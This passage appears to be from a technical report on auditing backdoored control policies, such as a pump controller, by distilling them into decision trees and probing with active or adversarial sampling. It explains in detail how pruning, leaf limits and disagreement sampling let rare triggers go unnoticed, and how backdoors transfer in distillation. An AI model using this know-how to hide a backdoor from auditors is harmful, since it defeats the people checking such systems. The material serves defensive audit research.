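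The threshold of 40 trigger samples assumes that R(T) is the error rate, as in the original method, but scikit-learn uses the total impurity of the leaves. With Gini impurity, the threshold falls by roughly half, to 20. With entropy, three or four trigger samples would be enough if about half of all samples lie above x = 0.5. Even with these measures, p is so small that no amount of nominal data would keep the branch at this α. An auditor who reports that a tree was "pruned" should therefore also report α and the measure used for R(T).

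Some trees are not pruned. OpenML, a public archive of machine learning experiments, lists scikit-learn's default pruning penalty as zero, so the software prunes only if the user sets a higher one.

Triggers that involve more sensors are harder to keep. A box that bounds d sensors on both sides needs 2d cuts, so its branch must lower the error rate by more than 2dα to be kept. For six sensors that threshold is 12α, and such a box will usually also be rarer than the pump's.

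### Minimum leaf sizes and depth limits

A user can also require every leaf to hold a minimum number of samples. The scikit-learn documentation suggests trying five first, but says one is often best for problems with few classes. With a minimum of five, a leaf around the pump's box needs at least three trigger samples to outnumber the two ordinary ones. For a 95% chance of drawing at least three, a user needs about 6.3 million independent nominal readings, compared with 3 million for at least one.

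The minimum leaf size can also be a percentage of the sample, in which case more data makes no difference. If every leaf must hold at least 0.1% of the states, trigger states can make up at most 0.1% of a leaf under the nominal distribution and 40% under the uniform one. Neither is a majority, so the leaf's action is "run" in both cases.

A depth limit caps the number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf. The table lists, in order, the cuts that CART makes toward the pump's box when it uses Gini impurity and the states are sampled uniformly.

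| Levels | Test added | Trigger states as a share of the leaf | Leaf's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x at least 0.5 | 0.08% | run |
| 2 | y at most 0.12 | 0.67% | run |
| 3 | y at least 0.10 | 4% | run |
| 4 | x at least 0.90 | 20% | run |
| 5 | x at most 0.92 | 100% | off |

The tree's action changes only at the fifth level. A four-level tree contains most of the box's boundaries but still runs the pump whenever the tank is at least half full. Milani and colleagues' six-level limit would allow this trigger but not a box in three sensors, which would need a seventh level.

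Greedy choices use up some of the depth. A tree that tested temperature first could isolate the box in four levels, with seven tests in all, but CART cuts at x = 0.5 first because that cut gains much more. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much greedy fitting can lose. In one of their tasks, the rewarded action depends on two readings jointly, and no single cut helps much. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 1, VIPER's three-level trees scored 0.34, while trees of the same depth that a solver had optimized as a whole scored 1.00. But the solver maximizes reward, not agreement with a network's actions, so its objective would not favor reproducing a backdoor.

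Farooq and Iqbal's results show how a reasonable depth limit could exclude a rare branch. Increasing the depth of their trees from 15 levels to 20 raised fidelity from 97.9% to 98.3% and added about 2,400 leaves, an average gain of roughly 0.0000017 per leaf. They preferred the shallower trees because the deeper ones took 71% longer to verify. The pump's branch would gain 0.00000025 per leaf, about a seventh of the average for the leaves they left out.

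### Averages in regression leaves

For continuous actions, a tree fitted by squared error gives each leaf the mean of its samples' actions. In the variable-speed pump example, a leaf might hold 500 samples. In 495 of them the network runs the pump at full speed (1.0), and in the other five, all from the trigger region, it stops the pump (0). Those five samples lower the leaf's output only from 1.0 to 0.99, a change nobody would investigate.

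If the tree minimizes absolute error instead, the leaf outputs the median, which here is exactly 1.0. The sampled trigger then has no effect on the tree's output.

### The leaf-purity model

Some methods record the disagreements between the network and the tree inside a leaf. Farooq and Iqbal measured each leaf's purity, the share of held-out samples on which the network chose the leaf's action. In the model they gave to a model checker, the drone takes that action with a probability equal to the purity, and otherwise takes one of the other four actions at random.

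A leaf-purity model treats every disagreement as independent noise. That is a sensible approximation for ordinary copying errors, which are scattered through a leaf for many small reasons, but a backdoor is deterministic. In the pump's single-test tree, the upper leaf has a purity of 99.92% under uniform sampling, so the model would give the pump a 0.08% chance of switching off at each reading, whatever the temperature. If the tank stayed in the trigger box for a minute, at one reading a second, the real network would switch the pump off at all 60 readings. Under the leaf-purity model, the chance of that is about 10⁻¹⁸⁶.

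The model gets the average frequency of "off" right but spreads it over the whole leaf, so it loses the fact that the bad actions occur together. Starting the model inside the box would not help, because the chance of "off" there is still 0.08%. The dilution is greater with five actions. Farooq and Iqbal report a mean purity of 0.94. In a leaf of that purity, each wrong action gets a probability of 1.5%, even if the network always takes the same wrong action in some corner of the leaf.

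They also tested how much the purities matter by setting them all to 1, which turns the model back into the plain tree. The computed collision probability fell from 0.3% to 0.25%, and none of their 18 properties changed between pass and fail. They read this as a sign of robustness, which is fair for ordinary errors. It is less reassuring for a backdoor, because the purities are the only part of the model that still reflects an absorbed trigger, and the results hardly depend on them.

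### Small disjuncts

The mean purity of 0.94 is lower than the trees' 97.9% fidelity, probably because the mean counts every leaf equally while fidelity counts every state equally, and small leaves are less pure than large ones. Machine learning researchers have known about this pattern for decades, and call a leaf or rule that covers few training examples a small disjunct. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) defined a disjunct's size as the number of training examples it classifies correctly.

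Weiss examined the problem on 30 data sets in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*. On one of them, a set of voting records, an unpruned tree had 50 leaves, 45 of which had a size below ten. These small leaves were wrong on about 25% of the test examples that reached them, compared with 6.9% for the whole tree. Leaves of size zero to four produced 73% of the errors but only 5% of the correct answers. The strength of the effect varied considerably between data sets, but errors were concentrated in the small leaves on all 30.

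Pruning removes most small disjuncts. On the voting records it lowered the error rate from 6.9% to 5.3%, which is good evidence for pruning in general. It is a bad choice for an auditor, though, because a leaf that held a rare trigger would also be a small disjunct and would probably be removed.

Small leaves are also more worth keeping in distillation than in the usual setting. A voting record may contain mistakes or omit whatever decided the vote. In distillation, the network itself produces the labels, so if the policy is deterministic and the tree receives the same inputs, a recorded "off" at x = 0.91 is what the network does there. The tree may still put a small leaf's edges in the wrong place, but the leaf reflects a real difference in the network's outputs.

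### When VIPER's weights help

VIPER's weights can put extra copies of a trigger state into the training set, which could carry it past these limits. The weights cannot help if the state was never visited, because Bastani and colleagues apply them only to states already in the pool. For a state that is in the pool, they change its expected share of the training set to

p′ = p·w_T/w̄

where p is now its share of the pool, w_T is its weight and w̄ is the pool's average weight. Say the trigger state has a weight of 80, the figure used earlier for an ordinary state with the tank nearly full, and the average is 4. A single trigger state among 100,000 would then appear about 20 times. That is enough for a minimum leaf size of five, since CART counts the copies as separate samples, but not for the pruning threshold of 40.

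However, VIPER's own formula, V(s) − min Q(s,a), does not give the trigger state a weight of 80. V is the reward that follows from the action the network actually takes. In the box, that action is "off", which is also the worst one available. If Q describes the real task, V equals the minimum and the weight is zero. VIPER would then never draw the state, even if the pool contained hundreds like it. The formula works for a network whose actions are good, which Bastani and colleagues assume of the network they use as a teacher.

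An auditor could replace V with the largest Q over all actions, which with the earlier numbers gives 100 − 20 = 80. This requires a trustworthy Q function, but Q usually comes with the network, from the same training that planted the backdoor. In the many networks that take the action with the highest Q, Q has to rank "off" above "run" in the box, and the gap between them depends on how the attacker trained the network. The trigger state would enter the training set many times if the gap were large and almost never if it were small.

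For networks without a Q function, VIPER computes the weights from log-probabilities, which do not make the trigger state stand out. If the network gives "run" a probability of 0.1% inside the box, the weight there is about 6.9, the same as in any ordinary state where the network is equally certain.

Q can also be used in fitting the tree. Li and colleagues propose a method that chooses a tree's cuts to maximize advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the network would have done. With an accurate Q, running the pump inside the box has an advantage of 80 and copying the network has an advantage of 0, so the method would reward a tree for leaving the backdoor out. That is useful if the tree will replace the network as controller, but bad for an audit, which is meant to find the backdoor. In their experiments the values came from the networks themselves, and a backdoored network's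 values would probably favor "off". They also tested a version that adds a penalty for each disagreement with the network, which encourages the tree to copy it.

The auditor could get a reliable Q only by learning one in an untampered simulator. It would then be simpler to list the sampled states where the network's action is far worse than the best one. The list would include the network's ordinary mistakes as well as any backdoor.

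### The missing experiment

There is no known published experiment in which researchers distilled a backdoored control policy into a decision tree and scored the tree on trigger states. The case for absorption therefore rests on how CART works and on indirect evidence such as Weiss's. The arithmetic is hard to dispute for a two-sensor pump, but it is not known how often absorption happens with real networks, whose backdoors can also affect neighboring states.

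The most closely related work looks for triggers directly in the network. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats detection as a planning problem and searches for sequences of actions that make the policy perform badly. It only needs to query the policy. Its "tree search" explores possible futures and does not produce a readable copy of the policy. Vyas and colleagues trained a classifier on the network's internal activations during clean episodes so that it could flag unusual activations.

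The experiment would not be difficult to run. In the easier variant of Ashcraft and colleagues' colored-wall environment, the trigger appears by chance in one episode in 216. If an auditor collected 1,000 episodes, as Farooq and Iqbal did, about five would contain the trigger. The auditor could then fit trees with different penalties, leaf sizes and depths, and measure how often each tree agrees with the network on trigger states alone.

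### Getting an absorbed trigger back

Reweighting by action is easy to try, and scikit-learn advises users to balance the classes before fitting because trees favor the common ones. This doesn't help with the pump, since "off" is a common action overall and is rare only in one place. Reweighting would help if the backdoor used an action that the network otherwise almost never takes.

Weaker pruning keeps the branches for sampled triggers, but it also keeps many branches unrelated to them. For one trigger state among 100,000 to keep its branch, α has to be below 0.0000025. Suppose the pump network's ordinary threshold rises from x = 0.49 in the coldest water to x = 0.51 in the warmest. A tree can only approximate this sloping line with a staircase. Under uniform sampling, it would use about ten leaves for the staircase at α = 0.0001 and at least 60 at α = 0.0000025. The extra leaves are false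 alarms, because they describe an ordinary boundary in needless detail.

A larger network would produce thousands of them. For trees with 1,800 nodes or more, Farooq and Iqbal suggest reading only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes on the paths to collision-prone leaves. An auditor who did that could easily miss a trigger leaf that survived elsewhere in the tree.

If a leaf moves or disappears when the tree is refitted on a new sample, that is poor evidence that the leaf was a false alarm. Small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree, so leaves fitted to chance details should move or disappear. But a trigger leaf that came from a single nominal sample would disappear too, because the next sample would probably contain no trigger state.

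A better option is to keep the readable tree unchanged and list every training state on which it disagrees with the network. With the tilted pump network and 100,000 uniform samples, the single-test tree would disagree on about 540 states. About 500 would lie within 0.01 of x = 0.5. The other 40 would cluster near x = 0.91, far from any boundary in the tree, where an engineer would notice them immediately on a plot.

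Leaf percentages would not reveal the trigger, because the upper leaf's purity would be 99.5% without it and 99.4% with it. The auditor therefore has to look at individual states, which is harder with many sensors. At Farooq and Iqbal's disagreement rate, 100,000 states would give about 2,100 disagreements, spread over 50 computed features and 1,800 leaves, and few states would be far from a boundary.

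For continuous actions, the equivalent is to sort the training states by residual, the difference between the network's action and the leaf's. In the 500-sample leaf, the five trigger states have residuals of 0.99 and the others 0.01, so the trigger states rank at the top. False alarms here come from controllers that are meant to change abruptly. If a pump is meant to jump from stopped to full speed at x = 0.5, and the tree puts the jump at 0.501, every sampled state between 0.5 and 0.501 has a residual close to 1.

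## Does sampling where models disagree find the trigger?

An auditor can recover an absorbed trigger from the list of disagreements only if at least one sampled state lies in the trigger region. With six or more sensors, random sampling is unlikely to produce such a state. Active sampling is meant to improve the odds by choosing each new batch of states based on the results of earlier queries.

Researchers developed disagreement-based sampling for problems where labeling takes a lot of work, such as when a person has to read each document, and it can save much of that work. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) cites an early experiment on text classification. In six of its ten categories, 999 selected examples gave a better classifier than the full set of 319,463. But the usual methods choose new queries where models already disagree,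 and a backdoor that nobody has sampled causes no disagreement they can detect.

### Three ways to choose the next states

Query by committee uses several surrogates instead of one. For the pump, it could work as follows.

1. Record 10,000 states and the network's action in each.
2. Fit five trees, each to a different random half of those states.
3. Generate a large set of candidate states and run all five trees on them.
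4. Query the network only where the trees disagree.
5. Add the new states to the training set, refit the trees and repeat.

*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) reviews the theory behind sampling where models disagree, including a 1997 proof that on some problems it needs exponentially fewer labels than random sampling.

In residual-guided sampling, the auditor runs a single surrogate and the network on a batch of states, notes where they differ, and draws the next batch from near those states. VIPER is closely related, but the weights it assigns to states don't depend on whether the current tree is wrong.

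Leaf-wise sampling draws new states inside each leaf as the tree grows. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) first fits a smooth distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, to the recorded states. To split a leaf, the method draws n states from the part of that distribution that satisfies all the tests leading to the leaf, queries the network on them, and picks the cut that lowers Gini impurity most. It expands the leaf whose best cut would lower impurity most, and stops when no cut would lower it. An ordinary CART tree has fewer samples at deeper levels, whereas this method can draw as many as it needs.

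In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) build a different kind of tree, in which each level is a time step. A simulator runs many copies of the system from one starting state, and the method groups them by the action the network takes next. It doesn't expand groups that are too small. If the number of groups reaches its limit, the method merges the remaining copies into the group with the closest action, so it too can lose a rare action.

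### Before the first hit

Suppose none of the first 10,000 states lies in the pump's trigger box. The committee's five trees place their thresholds at slightly different levels, perhaps between x = 0.498 and x = 0.502, and disagree only in that band. At x = 0.91 and y = 0.11 all five give "run", so sampling by disagreement never queries that point. Further rounds bring the thresholds closer together and concentrate the queries even more on a band 0.4 away from the box.

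Residual-guided sampling fails in the same way, because every known disagreement is near x = 0.5.

Leaf-wise sampling has a better chance of finding the trigger because it covers the whole leaf. The box makes up 0.08% of the leaf above x = 0.5. Bastani, Kim and Bastani used n = 200 for a pole-balancing controller. With uniform sampling, 200 states would have a 15% chance of including a trigger state, and 1,000 states would have a 55% chance. If none is included, all the sampled actions are "run", so no cut improves the fit and the method never splits that leaf.

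In practice the chance would be much lower, because the method samples from a distribution fitted to recorded states. If that distribution gives the box its nominal probability of one in a million, and the tank is at least half full half of the time, there is a 0.04% chance of at least one of 200 sampled states landing in the box.

A more varied committee might help, because different kinds of model can behave differently where they have no data. But any sensible model of the pump would extend "run" from x = 0.6 to x = 0.9. A committee would also agree everywhere if the recorded runs it was trained on contained only one action. *ReShap* had such runs for certain policies in two Atari games, and could not fit one type of surrogate to those policies as a result.

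### Clusters that uncertainty sampling misses

Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) described this problem in text classification and called it the missed cluster effect. In active learning, a program selects its own training examples, and it can overlook whole groups of documents. The researchers gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes this bias, but they described situations where active learning succeeds despite it.

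Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which the data lie in four groups along a line, with 45% in each outer group and 5% in each inner one. A program has to find a threshold that separates two classes, and it always queries the point closest to its current threshold. If its first random sample comes only from the outer groups, all later queries fall in just one of the inner groups. The program then settles on a threshold with a 5% error rate, although another threshold has an error rate of only 2.5%, and more queries do not correct this.

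Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, measured the effect on a program that learned to recognize names in text. They built a collection with one common and one rare type of name and started the program with sentences that contained neither. The program then ignored the rare type for more than 4,000 selected words. During that time it was confidently wrong about the rare names, so its uncertainty did not reveal the mistakes.

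The 2018 paper explains such failures as local minima of the error rate, where no small change to the model reduces its errors. The pump's single-test tree is also at a local minimum, because moving its threshold slightly in either direction doesn't correct its errors in the box. Only a new branch would help, and the program has no data that would lead it to add one.

The ways Tomanek and colleagues' program could recover apply less well to the pump. Their rare type made up about 0.6% of all words, nearly 6,000 times the box's nominal mass, and they say that finding a class by accident is very unlikely when it is extremely rare. They also found that selecting whole sentences helps when rare and common names appear together, as they often did in two real collections. The pump equivalent is querying complete simulated runs. A run that passes x = 0.5 may continue to x = 0.91, but the water would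 also have to be cold at that moment.

Later methods explore before they concentrate on uncertain points. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) found that a standard form of uncertainty sampling consistently performed poorly and linked this to clusters the sampling had not explored. *Poisson Reweighted Laplacian Uncertainty Sampling for Graph-based Active Learning* (2022) proves that an idealized version of its method can make only a limited number of queries in one cluster before it has queried every other cluster. Kuchling (2024) adds an exploration phase that uses a technique meant for discovering new classes. But *DEUCE* (2025) notes that remedies often need some labeled examples to start, which an auditor who has never hit the trigger does not have.

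Clustering methods also depend on gaps in the data to separate one cluster from the next. Nothing in the pump's readings marks the edges of the box, so the auditor can only spread queries evenly. A grid with a spacing of 0.02 is sure to hit a box of that width and takes about 2,500 queries. With six sensors, the same grid takes about 16 billion queries.

The auditor can get labels more easily than the text researchers could. Running five trees to decide whether to query the network about a state may take as long as the query itself. Query by committee therefore saves little time unless queries are slow, for example because the network runs only on the vendor's hardware.

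### Why a more cautious method doesn't help

One method avoids Dasgupta's trap by keeping every model that fits the labels so far, not just the best one or a small committee, and querying a state whenever any two of those models disagree. Theorists call it CAL, after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who proposed it in 1994. In the four-group example, it keeps all thresholds between the outer groups, so it still queries the group that the simpler program overlooks.

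For the pump, the models would have to include trees with enough tests to describe a small box. Before the first hit, almost any state in the upper half of the square could lie in such a box, so some tree that fits all the labels gives "off" there while the single-test tree gives "run". CAL therefore queries almost every state and becomes equivalent to random sampling.

The theory leads to the same result. Dasgupta gives the approximate number of labels that CAL needs to bring the error below ε as

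θ · v · log(1/ε)

compared with v/ε for random sampling. Here v measures how flexible the set of models is, and θ is the disagreement coefficient. To compute θ, take all models that differ from the correct one on at most a share r of states, find the share of states on which any of them differ from each other, and divide by r. When θ is small, the saving is enormous. For a single threshold, Dasgupta's example needs about 20 labels instead of a million.

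θ is large for small boxes that could be anywhere. The correct model of a clean pump is the single-test tree, and the trees within r of it include every tree that adds a wrong box of area r or less. Together these boxes cover the whole square, so θ is about 1/r. For the trigger box, r is 0.0004, so θ is about 2,500 and the advantage over random sampling disappears. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives a useful bound on θ for decision trees, but only under assumptions about the trees' structure and the data, which must exclude this case.

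*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method for learning trees of a fixed depth with yes-or-no inputs. The method picks the query that comes closest to halving the number of trees that still fit the answers so far. If the pump's trigger could be any of 2,500 equal boxes or absent, no query would come close to halving the possibilities. Each answer of "run" rules out one box, so confirming that a network has no trigger takes all 2,500 queries.

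Asking about a whole region at once would be much more efficient. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) lets the program ask whether all the examples in an interval have the same label. If the auditor could ask whether the network runs the pump everywhere in a given rectangle, about 12 questions would find the right box among 2,500. An ordinary query returns the action for only one state, so it cannot answer these questions.

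### After one hit

Once one query lands in the box, the auditor can easily find the box's edges. Suppose the query lands at x = 0.91 and y = 0.11. To find the right-hand edge, the auditor keeps y fixed and queries halfway between x = 0.91, where the network gives "off", and x = 1, where it gives "run". Each answer halves the interval that contains the edge. Ten halvings reduce even an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001, so about 40 queries locate all four edges to that precision.

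The search for the left edge must start at a level where the pump should run, such as x = 0.51, because below 0.5 "off" is the normal action. Bisection also assumes a single region with simple edges. If the region is irregular, bisection would find some points on its border, and these would still show the auditor roughly where the region lies.

Extra sensors add few queries to the work of outlining the box. A box in six sensors has 12 edges and takes about 120 queries to outline, whereas uniform sampling needs 47 billion queries for a 95% chance of the first hit.

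Residual-guided sampling also becomes useful after a query hits the trigger box. Suppose 7,500 uniform queries produce three hits, and the auditor draws 100 more states within 0.02 of each hit on both sensors. About 75 of these 300 states will lie in the box. Even with several thousand other states in the training set, that is enough for the tree to keep the trigger's branch under the pruning penalty of 0.0001 used earlier.

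Leaf-wise sampling can miss the trigger if it relies only on new draws. The first cut toward the box might isolate the strip where y is at most 0.12. A new uniform draw of 200 states in that strip has a 26% chance of containing no trigger state, in which case the method will stop there. An auditor should therefore keep every state from earlier draws.

According to Hanneke, active learning can nearly always reduce the number of labels needed to find a good model. But if the method must also establish that the model is good, in some cases no active method does better than random sampling. Auditing a clean network is one of these cases, because the auditor has to rule out small boxes everywhere and never gets a first hit to work from.

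### How much to explore, and where

The usual compromise is to spend some queries on exploration and the rest near known disagreements. If a share f of the queries is uniform and only those can find the trigger, the total for a 95% chance of a hit is about

N = 3/(f·p)

With f at one tenth and p at 0.0004, N is 75,000. The other 67,500 queries refine a threshold that bisection could locate with about a dozen. An auditor looking for a backdoor should therefore explore first and switch to the active methods only after finding something to examine.

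The choice of where to explore matters even more.

| States sampled | Trigger's share | Queries for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 |
| Uniform, both sensors from 0 to 1 | 0.0004 | 7,500 |
| Uniform, both sensors from −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Tank at least 85% full, any temperature | 0.0027 | 1,100 |
| Tank at least 85% full, temperature below 0.2 | 0.013 | 225 |

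Widening the sensor ranges can reach injected triggers that use impossible readings, such as a tank level of 1.2. But doubling each range multiplies the number of samples needed at the same density by four for two sensors and by 64 for six. The network was also never trained on such readings, so its actions there may be arbitrary, and many of the disagreements will be false alarms.

The last two rows are scenarios an engineer might suggest. They are efficient because a backdoor that switches the pump off does serious damage only when the tank is nearly full. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, propose something similar for text, restricting the search to documents likely to be relevant. However, sampling only within scenarios cannot find a trigger that lies outside all of them. Scenarios based on possible damage are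 safer than ones based on known faults, because an attacker can choose an unfamiliar cause but still needs a harmful result.

Disagreements in fault scenarios can also be false alarms. A network may have learned a legitimate response to a rare fault, such as stopping a pump that is about to overheat, while the surrogate has not.

Splitting the budget equally among the last four rows is a reasonable hedge, because it takes at most four times as many queries as choosing the best row, or about 900 for the pump. The auditor should also measure fidelity on a separate random sample, since an estimate from states chosen for their disagreements may be biased. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* simulates an expert who labels documents in small batches, and notes that her estimate of the classifier's accuracy is unbiased when the batches are random.

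### Measured results for control policies

No known study from 2025 or 2026 measures how much active sampling improves a surrogate of a control policy, with or without a backdoor. Recent distillation work still collects most of its states passively, as Farooq and Iqbal did. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* tracks reward during pruning, but reward would not reveal whether pruning had removed a rare branch.

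The best available figures are from the 2017 paper on leaf-wise sampling. In driving an underpowered car up a hill, its trees matched the controller in 81.3% of test states, compared with 78.6% for CART. On a pendulum with continuous actions, the mean squared error fell from 1.66 to 0.56. Both tests started from only 100 training states. Both scores are averages, so they don't measure how well the trees copied rare behavior.

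The same paper found that leaf-wise sampling makes trees more stable. On a medical data set with 20,000 samples for each estimate, 67% of corresponding nodes were identical when the method ran again, compared with 25% for an older method that also generated new data. This stability helps an audit because a leaf's disappearance in a second run is then better evidence that the leaf was a false alarm.

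### False alarms at ordinary boundaries

Active methods concentrate their queries near ordinary decision boundaries, and their false alarms cluster there too. Suppose the pump's surrogate has its threshold at x = 0.505 instead of 0.5, which can easily happen with a hundred training states. It then disagrees with the network in a strip 0.005 wide that spans all temperatures. The strip's area is 0.005, 12.5 times that of the trigger box. Among 7,500 uniform queries, about 38 disagreements would come from the strip and three from the box.

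If tank levels were evenly spread, the ratio under the nominal distribution would be at least 5,000 to one. The actual ratio would probably be higher, because a pump that switches at x = 0.5 tends to keep the level near 0.5. With six sensors, the ratio would be about 78 million to one even under uniform sampling, because the strip keeps its size while the box shrinks.

Active sampling is good at removing this kind of false alarm. About 13 bisection queries locate the threshold to within 0.0001, after which the strip is at most a quarter the size of the box. At least four out of five disagreements in a uniform sample would then be trigger states. The active methods don't find the trigger, but they can make it much easier to recognize in a sample that happens to include it.

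Disagreement is harder to remove along a slanted boundary. In the tilted pump network from the pruning example, the threshold rises from x = 0.49 to x = 0.51. A tree with one vertical cut disagrees with the network on an area of 0.005, the same as before, and more samples don't reduce it. A staircase of k equal steps reduces the area to 0.005/k, so the tree needs 13 steps to bring it below the area of the trigger box. Committee members trained on different samples also place their steps differently, so they keep disagreeing along the whole slope and drawing queries to it.

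A test that combines readings, such as "is x − 0.02y at least 0.49?", would copy this boundary exactly, but such tests are not always enough for real controllers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found tasks on which no tree with single-sensor tests came close to the network's performance. On a tennis game and a simulated walking robot, even 64-node trees with combined tests performed worse than the network.

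Near-ties between actions cause false alarms over wider areas. If a drone's target is diagonally ahead, flying up first and flying right first may be equally good. The network's choice can then depend on tiny numerical differences that no readable tree would reproduce, so the tree and the network may disagree throughout the region. Ranking disagreements by VIPER's weights would put these harmless ties last, if the auditor has a trustworthy Q function.

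## Do adversarially targeted queries find the trigger?

An auditor can use optimization to search for a trigger instead of sampling where models already disagree. A program starts from some state and repeatedly changes it, either to make the network depart further from the surrogate or to make the plant perform worse. The resulting states are the targeted queries. Such searches have found planted triggers in simulated robots and radio networks, in one setting in over 99% of attempts. They probably succeed in large part because those backdoors affect behavior well beyond the exact trigger, which not every backdoor does.

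### Two objectives

To search for disagreement, the program looks for the state that maximizes

D(s) = 1 − P(π̂(s) | s)

where P(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s. D is close to 0 where the network is confident in the surrogate's action and close to 1 where it is confident in a different one. Simply recording whether the two actions match would give only 0 or 1, with no sign that a search was getting closer. For continuous actions, D is the size of the difference between the two actions.

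To search for damage, the program looks for the starting condition s₀ that maximizes the expected cost of letting the network run the plant from there:

J(s₀) = E[Σ c(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state at time t and c is the cost of being in that state, for example 1 for every minute the tank stays at least 90% full. This is a closed-loop measure because each action affects the states that follow. It requires a simulator but no surrogate.

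In the pump example, the damage objective gives the search a larger target than the trigger box. Suppose the water's temperature stays constant while the tank drains. A run that starts at x = 0.97 and y = 0.11 begins outside the box, but the pump lowers the water level until the state enters the box, and then the pump stops. The same happens from every start with x of at least 0.90 and y between 0.10 and 0.12. Those starts cover an area of 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, five times that of the box, so 1,500 random starts give a 95% chance of finding one. Reaching the same chance with single queries took 7,500 of them, although a start requires a whole simulated run and a query requires one evaluation of the network.

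A damage search can miss a backdoor whose harm builds up slowly or falls outside the cost function. A disagreement search can find such a backdoor, but it also turns up many harmless differences.

### Why gradients rarely lead to a narrow box

Gradient search starts at a random state, computes the slope of D with respect to each sensor reading, moves all the readings slightly in the direction that raises D, and repeats. An auditor who has the network's weights can compute these slopes exactly, and otherwise can estimate them from extra queries. The tree contributes nothing to the slopes because its action is constant within each leaf.

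In most of the upper half of the pump's square, D is close to 0 and almost flat, and its slight slope probably leads away from the box. The network's confidence in "run" is likely to be lowest near x = 0.5, so its probability of "off" rises slightly as the level falls toward that threshold. A search that starts at x = 0.7 would then follow the slope to the ordinary boundary.

The search reaches the box only if it starts inside the box or in a surrounding border where the network's output has already begun to change. If the border is 0.05 wide on every side, the search must start in a square 0.12 wide, and 208 random starts give a 95% chance that at least one lands there. At 20 steps per start, that takes about 4,200 queries.

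| Method | Width of border | Queries, two sensors | Queries, six sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | any | 7,500 | 47 billion |
| Gradient search | 0.05 | 4,200 | 20 million |
| Gradient search | 0.005 | 67,000 | 82 billion |

*Queries for a 95% chance of reaching the trigger region, with 20 steps for each gradient search.*

Gradient search needs over 2,000 times fewer queries than uniform sampling when the border is wide and there are six sensors. When the border is narrow, it needs more queries than uniform sampling because it spends nearly all of its steps in flat areas.

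Trained backdoors often have some border, as in Ashcraft and colleagues' colored-wall environment. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting backdoors at run time, also reports that a backdoored policy's actions shift even on inputs without a trigger. But a backdoor can also be a hard-coded switch between a normal policy and a failing one, with no border. *PolicyGuard* (2026) argues that such backdoors make both gradient-based and optimization-based defenses completely ineffective. This is convincing for gradient-based defenses but too strong for methods that only try inputs and compare the outcomes, since these can still come across the trigger.

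Generator search replaces the single moving state with a second neural network, which learns to produce inputs on which the two models disagree. The auditor refits the copy on those inputs, which removes the old disagreements, so the generator must find new ones. This keeps the search from returning to the same ordinary boundary, but the generator still learns from gradients. Planning search works without gradients by trying sequences of actions in a simulator and extending the ones that did the most damage.

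### Disagreement search in image classifiers

The clearest test of whether disagreement search can carry a backdoor into a copy comes from image recognition. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained ten classifiers, each with a different backdoor, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The triggers were patterns that, when added to an image, made the classifier choose the attacker's chosen class. The researchers then distilled each classifier (the teacher) into another neural network (the student).

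When the researchers distilled students on 10,000 clean photographs, the backdoors did not transfer. With the trigger present, the students chose the attacker's class in at most 17.8% of tests. The researchers then tried three data-free methods, which are meant for people who have the teacher but not its training data. Each method transferred between three and eight of the ten backdoors with an attack success rate above 90%.

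Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not show which students had a backdoor. For one trigger, the student distilled on clean data had 77.5% accuracy and responded to the trigger 11.1% of the time. A student from one of the data-free methods had higher accuracy, 82.7%, but responded to the trigger 93.9% of the time.

Two of the data-free methods generate their own images by maximizing the disagreement between teacher and student. Hong and colleagues explain why this could reproduce a trigger. The student starts without the backdoor, so adding the trigger to an image increases the disagreement, and a generator rewarded for disagreement may produce something similar to the trigger. Their derivation shows only that the chance of this is above zero. They also scored images with a test that separated triggered photographs from clean ones very well, and some of the generated images scored like triggered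 ones.

However, the third method transferred two of the backdoors, with success rates of 99.6% and 100%, without searching for disagreement. It cuts patches from a single large picture without using the teacher to choose them, so disagreement search is not the only explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that the teacher's outputs also carry the backdoor. The teacher labels each image with a probability for every class, and these probabilities can contain traces of the backdoor even when the trigger is absent. One of the two triggers also looked like random noise, so some patches may have resembled it by accident.

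Transfer was unreliable. With one generating method, three backdoors transferred at over 90%, four at 17% to 75%, and three at under 10%. One trigger transferred at 96.9% with a 16-layer teacher but only 4.6% with a 40-layer teacher. Finding no backdoor in a student is therefore weak evidence that its teacher has none.

Parts of this experiment don't carry over to copying a controller into a readable tree. The student was a neural network, and the generators used its gradients as well as the teacher's. A tree has no gradients, so an auditor would first have to train a neural student, collect the inputs the generator produced during training, and fit the tree to the original network's actions on those inputs. A tree fitted to chosen actions also loses the probabilities that seem to have carried some of the backdoors.

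The shape of the trigger region matters even more. An image trigger works on almost any photograph, so almost every starting image has a triggered version nearby. The pump's trigger is one small box of states, and most other states are far from it. The injected triggers that Uddin and colleagues studied in radio controllers are more like the image case, because an attacker can add them to any incoming measurements.

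### Searching for failures nobody planted

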